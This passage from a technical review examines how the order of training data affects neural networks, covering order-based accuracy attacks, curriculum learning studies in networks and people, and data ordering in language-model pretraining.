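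The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary training than these figures suggest. The CIFAR-10 runs used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times its common default, and Shumailov and colleagues note that the effect depends on a sufficiently high learning rate. Still, the experiments showed that order can lower final accuracy as well as slow training. Checks that inspect training examples one at a time cannot detect a harmful order, because every example is genuine and unaltered.

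Later work gave a partial explanation. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) proves, for a class of optimisation problems, that the convergence guarantee is much weaker for a badly chosen order than for random shuffling, especially when there are many examples. Shuffling once and keeping that order gives as good a guarantee as reshuffling every epoch, so in this theory repeating an order does no harm by itself. The theory concerns the speed of convergence, though, and doesn't explain why a network that fits its training photographs almost perfectly should do worse on new ones.

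A more recent attempt to harm a network through order alone had a much smaller effect. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, chose a harmful order for 100 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST. Accuracy after five epochs was 95.04% instead of 95.93%, and the network was still improving overall. Each condition was run only once, so a difference this small could be ordinary variation. Arranging 50 digits did less damage than arranging 20, which also suggests that chance affected the results.

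Shuffling the training data differently can change a network's error rates for some groups even when its overall accuracy hardly changes. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network to predict income from US census data and measured the gap in its error rates between women and men. They did 50 runs in which only the shuffling varied and 50 in which only the starting weights varied. Different shuffles produced almost as much variation in the gap as changing both at once, while different starting weights produced little. The network's overall score remained stable. Ganesh and colleagues traced the variation to under-represented groups, for whom the network's predictions change easily, and found that the most recent batches had the most influence. The gap changed considerably even between consecutive epochs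 of a single run. This effect differs from LeDoux's, in which a repeated order gradually builds a lasting solution.

Data order may also affect which features an image classifier uses. In *Why Does It Look There?* (2026), a digit classifier retrained with a different data order relied on different parts of the image to tell a 2 from a 7, and mistook more 7s for 2s. But there were only two runs, which is too few to attribute the change to order.

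### When repetition is not enough

LeDoux's account implies that a fixed order should help only if its accidental patterns suit the task. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) compared fixed and fresh orders on a task that such patterns have no obvious reason to suit. It trained a network on 256 examples whose answers are strings of bits. Each run was limited to a million updates, which is 62,500 passes through the data at the smallest of the four batch sizes. Both kinds of order were tested with the same five sets of starting weights.

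Repeating the same order made no difference, even with a small training set and a very large number of passes. Median accuracy on individual bits was about 74% with a fixed order, with a fresh order, and when every update used all 256 examples. The networks got less than 0.25% of complete answers right.

LeDoux argues that useful orders exist well beyond modular arithmetic, and cites GraB, a 2022 method that uses earlier gradients to choose the next epoch's order. GraB speeds up training on both photographs and text, but this doesn't show that the finished network follows a different rule.

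On present evidence, order can decide what a network generalises to when the examples are too sparse to reveal the rule, the network trains on them many times, and each pass repeats an ordering pattern that is useful for the task. A sequence that keeps pushing the weights in a harmful direction can also lower final accuracy, even with plenty of data. When there are enough examples and they are reshuffled for each pass, order mostly affects how soon the network learns and how it handles a minority of uncertain cases. Single-pass language-model pretraining never repeats a sequence, so the build-up across epochs in LeDoux's experiment cannot occur there.

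## Does going from easy to hard help?

The orders that helped LeDoux's network suited the arithmetic of one task. A curriculum relies on some examples being easier than others, which is true of almost every task. Teachers and animal trainers have long started with the easy ones. In *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021), Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe describe the first experiment on this practice, a 1927 study in which dogs learned to tell visual patterns apart.

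*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) names two precursors to curriculum learning in neural networks, by Elman in 1993 and by Rohde and Plaut in 1999. Both explored withholding examples at first or letting the network grow during training, but their results differed. Bengio and colleagues generalised the method and gave it the name curriculum learning in 2009.

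### Score, pacing and direction

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, break a curriculum down into three choices.

The *scoring function* gives each example a difficulty. One option is the example's loss under a network already trained on the data. Another is the epoch from which a network classifies the example correctly for the rest of training. A third, the *c-score*, is how often networks classify the example correctly when it was left out of their training set.

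The *pacing function* sets how many of the lowest-scored examples are available at each step, and training draws its batches at random from these. Wu and colleagues describe the pace with two numbers: b, the fraction of the data available at the start, and a, the fraction of the run that passes before all the data is available.

A curriculum can introduce examples easiest first, hardest first (an anti-curriculum) or in random order. In a *random curriculum*, the set of available examples grows on the same schedule as in the other two, but difficulty doesn't affect which examples enter early.

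In the example of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, let b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, with a single jump from the small set to the full one. The first 8,000 of the 10,000 views go to the 200 easiest pictures, 40 views each. The last 2,000 cover all 1,000 pictures, two views each. An easy picture therefore appears 42 times and a hard one twice, so the curriculum greatly changes how often pictures appear as well as their order. The choice of difficulty score also matters. If the score comes from a network that relies on background colour, cows on beaches count as hard, and the first four fifths of the run contain only pictures on which the colour rule works.

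### Twenty-five thousand networks

By 2020, researchers had reported that easy-first and hard-first orders each helped in some studies and failed in others. Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 networks to find out why. They first checked that an example's difficulty doesn't depend mainly on the network used to measure it. Across 142 combinations of architecture and training method, networks learned the CIFAR-10 photographs in a broadly consistent order, especially within one family of architectures. Different difficulty scores also ranked the photographs similarly.

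In the main test, they trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 35,200 steps, or about 100 epochs. They tried 180 pacing functions in each of the three directions, with three seeds each, and compared the results with those of 540 ordinary runs that shuffled the full dataset.

Many of the curricula beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 would do so by luck alone. Wu and colleagues therefore gave ordinary training the same number of chances, by sorting its 540 runs into 180 groups of three and taking the group with the best average. No curriculum in any direction beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. On CIFAR-10, the curriculum with the best average was a random one. A similar search on FOOD101, which has 75,000 training photographs of food, also found no significant benefit.

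One likely reason is that networks already learn easy examples first. Wu and colleagues recorded when networks learned each picture, and found that easy-first and random curricula left the usual order almost unchanged, while hard-first curricula altered it. An easy-first schedule may therefore mostly duplicate what gradient descent does on shuffled data.

Easy-first curricula helped in two situations, one of which was short training. They beat ordinary training when it lasted 1,760 steps (about five epochs) or 352 steps (about one epoch, which is usual for language models), and the gain was larger at 352 steps. Hard-first curricula did not beat ordinary training at either length.

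The other setting where easy-first training helped was training on wrong labels. Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20% and 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, and easy-first curricula won by a large margin at every level. The best schedules at 20% and 60% noise never included the mislabelled pictures, which score as hard. The gain at those two levels comes from selection, so deleting the same pictures and shuffling the rest could produce it too.

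The study is strong evidence against routinely using curricula to improve image classifiers. It provides less evidence about other tasks, or about curricula that adapt to the learner, since it fixed every difficulty score before training.

### Difficulty or the amount of data?

A curriculum changes the amount of training data as well as its difficulty, so the growing dataset might be what helps. Random curricula, which grow the dataset without ordering it by difficulty, also beat ordinary training at 352 steps, so some of the gain at that budget comes from starting with a small set. Easy-first curricula still did clearly better than random ones.

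*Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) makes the same comparison stage by stage, against a baseline that adds data at the same pace without ranking it by difficulty. After training on the first 20% of the data, the curriculum reached 69.81% accuracy and the baseline 61.13%. The gap narrowed as training approached the full dataset. Ranking by difficulty therefore had a benefit beyond the amount of data, but mainly in making learning faster.

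This comparison still doesn't control for how often each example is seen, because examples introduced early are seen more. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) controls for this by comparing the curriculum with a fixed mixture that gives each difficulty level the same total exposure as the curriculum does. Moving smoothly from easy to hard gave better results on the hardest levels than the fixed mixture, and moving from hard to easy often gave worse results, so order can matter even when exposure is equal. But the same easy-to-hard path could help or hurt, depending on how fast training moved along it and how narrowly it concentrated on the easiest levels at the start and the hardest at the end.

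The optimizer can also produce gains that have nothing to do with difficulty. Adam scales its steps according to the size of recent gradients, so its steps can become unusually large when harder examples follow easy ones with small gradients. *Curriculum Learning with Adam* (2023) found that this interaction acted as a temporary change in the learning rate, which speeds up training if the original rate was badly chosen. With well-chosen settings, Adam without a curriculum beat every curriculum tested, on both images and text. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that curriculum experiments rarely separate the effect of the examples from the effect of what the optimizer has stored. A reported gain is weak evidence for a curriculum if the learning rate was not tuned for the run without one.

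### Learning what to ignore

Saglietti and colleagues looked for the conditions under which order should matter, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. A "teacher" network with one layer of weights labels each example by the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Only a fraction ρ of the teacher's weights are nonzero, so the other inputs are irrelevant. A "student" network of the same shape learns from the labelled examples and has to find suitable weights for the relevant inputs while eliminating its weights on the irrelevant ones.

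Easy and hard examples differ only in clutter. The relevant inputs always have variance 1. The irrelevant inputs have variance Δ, which is 0 in easy examples and 1 in hard ones, like a cow photographed against a blank wall and then in a busy farmyard. The student's accuracy is

½ + (1/π) · arcsin( R / √(T(Q_r + ΔQ_i)) )

R is the overlap between the teacher's weights and the student's relevant weights. T, Q_r and Q_i are the squared sizes of the teacher's weights, the student's relevant weights and the student's irrelevant weights.

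Suppose the student's relevant weights point nearly the right way, with R/√(TQ_r) = 0.9, but its irrelevant weights are just as large, so Q_i = Q_r. The formula gives an accuracy of 85.6% on easy examples and 72.0% on hard ones. If the irrelevant weights shrank to zero, accuracy on hard examples would also rise to 85.6%.

Starting with easy examples helps the student learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its input and to the student's error. In easy examples the irrelevant inputs are zero, so only weight decay acts on their weights, gradually shrinking them while the relevant weights improve. By the time harder examples make the irrelevant inputs nonzero, the student's errors are smaller, so these inputs disturb their weights less than they would have at the start.

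When Saglietti and colleagues showed each example once and tuned the settings separately for each order, easy-first always beat shuffling. Hard-first also beat it over a sizeable range of dataset sizes, and was the best order for small datasets with few easy examples. The researchers suggest that very noisy examples can be so disruptive that the student never learns much from them, and that it makes better use of the clean ones if they come last. These results may explain why both orders have had advocates. The improvements were modest and mostly in speed, but they can't come from frequency or dataset size, because every order used the same examples once each.

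The advantage disappears when every input is relevant. Saglietti and colleagues point to a matching experiment by Pashler and Mozer, published in 2013, in which people learned to sort cartoon demons by a feature such as horn length. Easy-first training helped a great deal when three quarters of the features were irrelevant and not at all when none were. (Infants may reduce clutter for themselves by holding objects close.)

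The result changes if the student trains on the easy examples until it stops improving and then does the same with the hard ones. The loss in this model is convex, so the student ends at the minimum for the hard examples whatever it learned from the easy ones. To preserve the earlier learning, Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty to the second phase, (γ₁₂/2)‖W₂ − W₁‖², which pulls the new weights W₂ towards the first-phase weights W₁ with a strength set by γ₁₂. With this penalty, when few inputs were relevant, both easy-first and hard-first training improved final accuracy over training on everything at once, and easy-first was nearly always better. When more than half of the inputs were relevant, splitting the data could reduce it.

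This is loosely consistent with the lack of benefit in Wu and colleagues' long runs, but a deep network's loss isn't convex, so the early phase could still have some effect on the final result.

### A parity that shuffled training misses

A stronger theoretical result concerns *parity*, a task that is very hard to learn by gradient descent. Each input is a string of d bits, written as +1 or −1. The answer is the product of k particular bits, and the network has to learn which ones. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies data in which most inputs are *dense*, with about as many −1s as +1s, and a small fraction are *sparse*, with mostly +1s.

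In one example, the input is four bits and the hidden rule is y = x₁x₂x₃, so x₄ is irrelevant. A network could start by finding which single bits tend to agree with y, as measured by the average of y times the bit.

- On dense inputs, y·x₁ equals x₂x₃, because x₁ times itself is always 1. The average of x₂x₃ is zero. The average of y·x₄ is zero as well, so no single bit gives any hint.
- On sparse inputs where each bit is −1 only 10% of the time, a bit averages 0.8. The average of y·x₁ is then 0.8² = 0.64, and the average of y·x₄ is 0.8⁴ = 0.41. The relevant bit stands out by 0.23.

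A sparse input with a single −1 shows why. The answer flips to −1 if the −1 is in one of the first three positions and stays at 1 if it is in the fourth.

In a mixture of the two kinds where only 1% of inputs are sparse, the gap falls from 0.23 to 0.0023. Detecting a gap a hundred times smaller against similar noise takes roughly ten thousand times as many examples. Picking out the sparse inputs first needs far fewer examples, since about one in every hundred is sparse. It also requires no knowledge of the rule, because a program can find the sparse inputs by counting the −1s.

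Abbe and colleagues proved this for *noisy* gradient descent, in which every gradient has a limited size and a small random error. The theorem applies when the parity involves at least six bits and sparse inputs make up less than about 1/d³ of the data, or one in a million for strings of 100 bits. A two-layer network trained first on sparse inputs and then on all the data learns the parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to d. On unsorted data, no fully connected network of similar size can do much better than guessing in that many steps, whatever its depth, loss function or learning rate.

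The theorem shows only that shuffled training needs more steps, not that it would never succeed. The proof of success assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other, and the proof of failure covers only gradient descent with added noise. Experiments suggest that the effect doesn't depend on these details. Abbe and colleagues trained all the layers of a deeper network together, by ordinary gradient descent, on parities (products of a few bits out of 100). With sparse inputs first, the network learned every parity they tried from 100,000 examples. When sparse inputs were very rare, shuffled training needed a million examples to learn a five-bit parity.

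When half of the inputs were sparse, however, the curriculum gave no benefit and could slow training. This suggests that showing the sparse inputs more often, in random order, might work about as well as showing them first. The curriculum also did little for some other targets, such as the average of a two-bit and a six-bit product. On a sum of separate five-bit and six-bit products, it helped mainly with the five-bit product.

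A shortage of usable signal may also explain why curricula help more in reinforcement learning than in classification. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) analyses an agent that rarely receives a reward because only very specific actions earn one. Without a curriculum, such an agent can take exponentially long to learn.

### Undoing a rule that is too simple

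People benefit from curricula more reliably than networks do. *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* (2026) tested 200 people on a perceptual task and found that gradually increasing difficulty worked better than constant or random difficulty. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed an explanation in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* and tested it on both people and networks.

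Their 207 participants sorted cartoon bugs into good and bad. The eight bugs combined two versions each of wings, body pattern and antennae. One feature gave the right answer for six bugs, and the other two bugs were exceptions. Everyone had 240 practice trials with feedback, in five blocks of 48, and 60 of the trials showed exceptions. In the simple-to-complex order, the share of exceptions rose from zero in the first block to half in the last. It fell from half to zero in the complex-to-simple order and stayed at a quarter in the mixed order. Total exposure to each bug was therefore the same in all three orders.

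Rubruck and colleagues also trained 207 small networks, each on the exact sequence of trials that one participant had seen. They then classified each learner's answers in a final test by the strategy that fitted them best.

| Order | People using rule and exceptions | People using rule only | Networks using rule and exceptions | Networks using rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
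| Mixed | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

With the mixed order, both people and networks began by applying the one-feature rule to everything. Their accuracy on exceptions fell below 50%, which shows that they were using the wrong rule rather than guessing. Rubruck and colleagues call this early reliance on one feature a *simplicity bias*. Networks that start with small weights first learn whatever explains most of the variation in the answers, which here is the single feature. Their internal responses to the bugs then differ mainly along one dimension. The other features produce almost no activity, so the gradients that could teach the network to use them are weak.

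The simple-to-complex order makes this bias worse at first. By the second block, 87.5% of people trained in this order were using the rule alone, and the networks' accuracy on exceptions had dropped to about 22%. But the exceptions then arrive in growing numbers, and a learner with a firm rule gets nearly all of them wrong, which produces a strong and frequent error signal. The networks' responses to the two exceptions moved further apart than under the mixed order, while the separation between ordinary good and bad bugs was about the same under both orders. Rubruck and colleagues conclude that the curriculum helps learners recover dimensions they had stopped using, an effect they call "unlearning".

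Learners on the simple-to-complex order had just practised the exceptions, which could explain their advantage on them. To test this, Rubruck and colleagues gave every network 48 more trials with the usual quarter of exceptions. The advantage on exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The disadvantage of the complex-to-simple order disappeared, so in networks it was due only to recency. The researchers did not run this control on people, so recent practice could still explain part of the human results.

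If curricula work by undoing an over-simple rule, they should help more when learners hold that rule more strongly. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first learned to sort a different set of bugs. One group needed a single feature, and the other had to combine two. Both groups then did the original task, in either the mixed or the simple-to-complex order. After one-feature training, 78.8% of people given the simple-to-complex order were using the rule and its exceptions by the last block, compared with 41.7% of those given the mixed order. After two-feature training, the figures were 73.4% and 51.4%. Networks showed the same pattern, with the curriculum producing a gain on exceptions of 5.1 points after one-feature training and 1.8 points after two-feature training.

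As a control, Rubruck and colleagues froze the networks' hidden layer so that earlier training could no longer compress what the layer represented. The difference between the two groups disappeared, as the theory predicts, but the frozen networks still gained about 11 points from the curriculum, more than the ordinary ones did. Recovering lost dimensions therefore can't fully explain why the order helps, at least in networks, and recency may account for part of the rest.

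### When the direction makes no difference

A second study from Oxford found a large benefit from training on simple examples but no benefit from putting them first. In *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task*, Mi and Summerfield (2026) asked people to predict sun or rain from geometric shapes. Each of six shapes had a fixed weight as evidence, and the weights of the shapes on screen added up. One group trained mainly on single shapes and the other mainly on sets of three. The single-shape group did better on a test with three shapes at a time, although it had practised such trials less. It also did better on combinations that nobody had seen in training.

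Mi and Summerfield explain this by how people assign credit to the shapes. Suppose a square and a circle each count +1 towards sun, a diamond counts −1.5, and the sun comes out. A learner who adds up the evidence gets +0.5, expects sun with a probability of 62%, and makes a small correction. A learner who considers the diamond alone expects sun with a probability of only 18%, so weakens the link between diamonds and rain more than twice as much. People seem to use both methods, and to consider one shape alone when adding up is too much effort. When only one shape is shown, the two methods give the same answer, so the shortcut causes no error.

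This theory predicts that single-shape trials should help whenever they come in training. Mi and Summerfield tested this prediction by increasing the number of shapes per trial from one to three for some people and decreasing it from three to one for others. Both groups did about as well as people trained on single shapes, and better than people trained only on three-shape trials.

They also improved three-shape training without using any single shapes. They kept the frequency of each shape constant but changed which shapes appeared together, so that more combinations strongly predicted sun or rain. Accuracy rose to the level of single-shape training. Favouring ambiguous combinations instead gave the worst results. Accuracy in this task depended heavily on what the examples contained and very little on their order.

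The two tasks differ in what the simple examples teach. A weight learned from one shape remains correct when other shapes are added, so it is useful whether it is learned early or late. In the bug task, the rule that fits the simple examples gives the wrong answer for every exception, and what a learner does next depends on whether it has already seen the exceptions.

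## Does order matter when a language model sees each text once?

Easy-first curricula helped Wu and colleagues' image classifiers in runs of about one epoch, so curricula look promising for language-model pretraining too. But web pages don't come labelled as easy or hard, so researchers have to choose a score to stand in for difficulty. Any such score also tends to sort texts by topic, source and quality, which makes the results hard to interpret.

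### Two hundred models

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 language models, most with 0.5 billion weights and 10 billion tokens of English web text. They tried scoring texts by six measures: length, readability, variety of vocabulary, compressibility, average number of tokens per word, and *perplexity*, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly.

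The simplest curriculum sorted all the texts by a single difficulty score. Others divided the texts into ten groups by difficulty and went through the groups in turn, drawing texts at random within each. Still others went from easy to hard ten times, with new texts each time.

For five of the six scores, a model trained on strictly sorted texts began with higher average accuracy on eight standard tests than one trained on shuffled text. This lead held for about the first 4 billion tokens, then narrowed or disappeared. Sorting by perplexity gave a strong start but a late decline, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy text among the least predictable examples.

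The best arrangements reached the shuffled model's best score in 18% to 45% fewer steps. The 45% figure is slightly generous because it counts the steps saved in reaching 99.5% of that score, and the last 0.5% can take many steps once progress has slowed. The lead held on average when the researchers ran six of the successful settings three times each. But the eight tests are poor measures of models this small, and on three of them a model of this size scored no better than guessing.

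### Order or selection?

A curriculum may do well early only because the bad text comes later. Zhang and colleagues checked this with three curricula whose scores peaked before the end of training and then fell: the texts sorted by vocabulary, the texts sorted by length, and the ten groups ranked by compression. For each, they shuffled the texts used up to the peak and trained a new model on them.

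The new model beat the one trained on the full shuffled corpus, so leaving out the highest-scored texts helped even without the ordering. But it did worse than the original curriculum, which used the same texts in order, so the ordering helped too. The comparison slightly favours the ordered runs, because the researchers cut the data at the point where those runs happened to score best.

Their experiments with a curriculum as a warm-up provide a cleaner test. One model read 10 billion tokens sorted by vocabulary and another read the same tokens shuffled. Both then read the same 10 billion new tokens in shuffled order. The first model finished 2.6% ahead. Neither the choice of texts nor what the models read last can explain this lead, because both models read the same texts once each and the second half of training was the same for both.

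The lead grew to 3.5% when the second phase started from the curriculum's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) instead of its last. Starting from that checkpoint skips the texts with the most varied vocabulary, so the larger lead reflects both order and selection. Some of the other curricula also changed the mix of texts. One schedule drew about a quarter of its tokens from the hardest tenth of the texts and less than 1% from the easiest tenth.

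The optimizer may account for part of the gain. Every run used the same constant learning rate, and the experiments with Adam showed that a curriculum can partly make up for a badly chosen rate. No run ended with the usual learning-rate decay, so the shuffled model may also have performed worse than it could have.

### Thirty times as much text

Elgaar and Amiri trained smaller models for much longer. Their models had between 14 million and 410 million weights, and two further runs used 1 billion weights. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens. The smallest therefore trained on more than 20,000 tokens per weight, compared with 20 in Zhang and colleagues' main runs. Elgaar and Amiri sorted the texts by how varied their verbs were, how common their words were, or the average age at which people learn those words.

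The researchers tested whether order changes the course of training by describing the weights at many points with 14 statistics and fitting a *hidden Markov model*. This model assumes that training moves between a few hidden phases and infers them from the statistics. With five phases, training followed the same map of phases under every order, and the orders differed mainly in how long the model spent in each phase. The fit used only the 14-million-weight models, so it gives little evidence about larger ones, and a five-phase description could miss finer differences.

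The different orders gave similar losses up to 60 billion tokens. Later in training, the loss of the small models trained on shuffled data began to rise again. In models of up to 160 million weights, a few strong patterns came to dominate the output layer, which is a sign that a small model has run out of capacity. The sorted runs largely avoided this. The difference between sorted and shuffled runs had almost disappeared at 410 million weights and was small at 1 billion. The benefit here was stability late in an unusually long run, whereas the benefit Zhang and colleagues found was a faster start.

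Order also affected some grammatical skills in small models. In models with 70 million weights, sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of *wh*-question from 63.9% to 77.5%, while sorting by word frequency cut accuracy on phrases such as "at least" from 75.5% to 43.8%. Both effects reversed at 410 million weights, where sorting by verb variety lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and sorting by word frequency raised it by 3.5 points. Models above 31 million weights had only one run per order, so chance may explain some of these differences.

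A more basic problem is that the difficulty scores partly reflect the type of text. Elgaar and Amiri used the Pile, which mixes computer code, scientific papers and web pages. Code tends to score low on all three measures and is also easy to predict. Sorting by word frequency therefore puts much of the code near the start, many medical abstracts in the middle and a lot of general web text at the end. The highest verb scores go to texts such as lists of Spanish verbs with English translations.

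A benefit from sorting could come from rising difficulty or from the sequence of sources. Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-based order of the texts for a 31-million-weight model, and the accuracy advantage late in training disappeared. The direction of sorting evidently matters, but reversing it also reverses the sequence of sources. Sorting the texts separately within each source would help distinguish the two explanations.

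### Keeping some variety

Strictly sorting texts by any score has the drawback of filling each batch with similar texts. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, measured the effect by training a 160-million-weight model on a billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages scored for educational value. Average accuracy on eight tests was 37.09% with shuffled text and 37.61% with text sorted from low scores to high. It rose to 38.20% when they cut the sorted stream into short windows and shuffled the texts inside each. These gains are small, but repeated shuffled runs varied by only about 0.08 points.

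Sorting also caused forgetting within a single pass. The model's perplexity on the lowest-scored tenth of the texts fell early in training, then rose again in the second half, when the model was reading only high-scored text. Dai and colleagues prevented this without repeating any text. They split the sorted texts alternately into two piles and trained on one pile after the other, so the model went from low to high scores twice. Accuracy was 38.19% with two piles, but with 100 piles it was 36.97%, about the same as for shuffled text. The gain depended on long stretches of rising scores as well as an occasional return to low-scored text.

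These results are only indirect evidence about difficulty. A high score in FineWeb-Edu means that a page is useful, so the sorted stream also runs from worse text to better, and the gain could come from ending training on the best text.

### When the best direction changes

If human ideas of difficulty are the obstacle, a score computed from the model might work better. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) ranked documents by *influence*, measured as the similarity between a document's gradient and the average gradient of the whole training set, so typical documents score higher than unusual ones. They trained RoBERTa and Llama models, with about 100 million weights each, on corpora of roughly 10 million words.

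The gains over shuffling reached 12.4 percentage points for RoBERTa and 4.6 for Llama. But the curriculum with the largest gain selected documents rather than ordering them: it discarded the less influential half on each pass and shuffled the rest. On the same corpus, RoBERTa also gained 11.8 points from a simple hand-made sequence of sources, so its shuffled baseline may have been poor. Sorting documents by ascending or descending influence worked about equally well. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from putting similar documents in the same batch, although Dai and colleagues found the opposite. Most of these curricula involved ten passes over the corpus, and each model had a single run, so the results are weak evidence about pretraining with one pass.

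Fine-tuning experiments show more clearly how much the best order can vary. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the models' accuracy on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) when the training problems were ordered by number of reasoning steps.

| Model and test | Shuffled | Fewest steps first | Most steps first |
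|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 4B, GSM8K | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 18.6% | 21.9% | 20.3% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 4B, MATH | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |

Starting with long problems was best for all three models on GSM8K but for none on MATH. Changing the measure of difficulty could also reverse the result. When Jia and colleagues ranked the problems by perplexity instead, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 65.4% with easy problems first and 60.2% with hard ones first. Each test had 512 problems, which gives a margin of error of about four points on the higher scores, so many of the differences could be due to chance, though Llama's ten-point gap on GSM8K is less likely to be.

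Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer an explanation for such reversals. A curriculum ends on hard examples, so it works only if training on these also maintains performance on easier ones. To first order, a gradient step on difficulty level j changes the loss on level i by −η(g_i · g_j), where g_i and g_j are the two levels' gradients. Ding and Ye divide this by the change that a step on level i itself would cause:

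Re(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i)

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients are (2, 0) for easy examples and (1, 3) for hard ones. The ratio of their dot product to the squared length of the easy gradient is 2/4 = 0.5, so a step on hard examples lowers the easy loss half as much as a step on easy examples would. If the hard gradient were (−1, 3), the ratio would be −0.5 and the step would raise the easy loss.

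They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight model on three tasks. For Sudoku, the hardest puzzles had high ratios for all the easier levels, and an easy-to-hard order was best, with 20.5% accuracy against 16.4% for shuffling. For programming, transfer was weak and shuffling scored higher, at 60.7% against 58.0%. Transfer was also weak for arithmetic word problems, where the best of the three schedules was a curriculum that drew half of each stage at random from all levels. Three tasks are too few to establish a general rule. A schedule that used the ratios to choose each stage's mix beat all the fixed schedules, but it changed how often each level appeared as well as the order.

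### Web text in date order

Training texts can also follow publication order. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained two 6-billion-weight models on 2.5 trillion tokens each from Common Crawl, an archive of repeated web crawls. One model was trained on crawls from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order, and the other on crawls from 2020 to 2024 in shuffled order.

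On general language and knowledge tests, the date-ordered model lagged behind the shuffled one for much of the run but finished level with it. Part of the lag came from the older crawls themselves. Using text from 2024 for the final learning-rate decay of the checkpoint from the end of 2021 raised its score from 71.7% to 73.2%.

The models scored differently on questions about facts that change over time. Fabre and colleagues wrote more than 7,000 such questions, including who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. Most of the wrong options were correct answers for other years, so a model had to match each fact to its year. The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance, about 25%, on 2024, even though its training data included text from that year. The date-ordered model scored 32.4% on 2020 and 38.6% on 2024.

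Fabre and colleagues suggest that older facts dominate a shuffled corpus because successive crawls keep collecting the same old pages. When the texts are in date order, the model sees the newer answer last and its weights shift towards it. The preference for newer answers survived the learning-rate decay at the end of training, so the last few batches alone don't explain it.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the date-ordered model was also trained on crawls from 2025, which still mention events of 2024. The yearly checkpoints are better evidence. Each did best on the year just before its data ended, and later checkpoints lost some relative strength on earlier years.

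Recovering the older facts proved difficult. Averaging the weights of all eight yearly checkpoints reduced accuracy on 2024 from 38.6% to 24.6%, and on 2018 from 34.1% to 29.7%. Replaying text from 2020 during the final decay helped slightly with old facts in the multiple-choice test but made the model worse on 2021 to 2025. *TiC-LM* (2025) provides a larger testbed, with 114 successive crawls, for comparing ways to add new knowledge while keeping the old.

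### Speed, quality and scale

The evidence on larger models is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' warm-up experiments, sorting by vocabulary improved results by 2.1% at 1 billion weights and 2.0% at 3 billion. Dai and colleagues tuned an ordering on their smallest runs, then applied it to 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The ordering combined a rising trend in scores with some return to earlier scores and, optionally, local shuffling. The gains were 2.6, 2.7, 1.2 and 2.4 percentage points at 160 million, 470 million, 1 billion and 1.7 billion weights. These results don't show the steady decline with size that Elgaar and Amiri found.

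Much of the disagreement may come from which texts the models saw last. Dai and colleagues' models finished on the most educational pages, and Zhang and colleagues' warm-up models finished on ordinary shuffled text. Elgaar and Amiri's models finished on texts with extreme word statistics, including keyword spam and verb lists. A small model near its capacity limit may still gain from this order because it makes training more stable, while a larger model needs the added stability less.

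A suitable order can therefore speed up learning early in a single pass, at least for models of up to 3 billion weights. The evidence that it improves the final model is weaker, because the gains are a few points at most and are often confounded with data selection, better text at the end of training or an untuned learning rate. The difficulty-ordered pretraining runs used at most 3 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, so they don't show whether a curriculum would help a leading model. In the 6-billion-weight experiment, ordering text by date produced no gain in general ability, but it did affect which of several conflicting facts the model learned best.

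## When in training should the best data be shown?

Developers of language models usually save their best text for the end. After pretraining on broad web text, they run a shorter phase called *mid-training* on a smaller collection that is richer in mathematics, code and other carefully chosen material. Some use only high-value data in this phase, as in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), where the learning rate decayed at the same time. Others keep some pretraining data, which made up 10% of the mix in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

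A model forgets less of the data it sees late in training, because fewer updates follow it. But the learning rate usually shrinks towards the end, so late data also changes the weights less. If the rate is near zero by the last batch, the model hardly learns from that batch.

### Rising quality, shrinking steps

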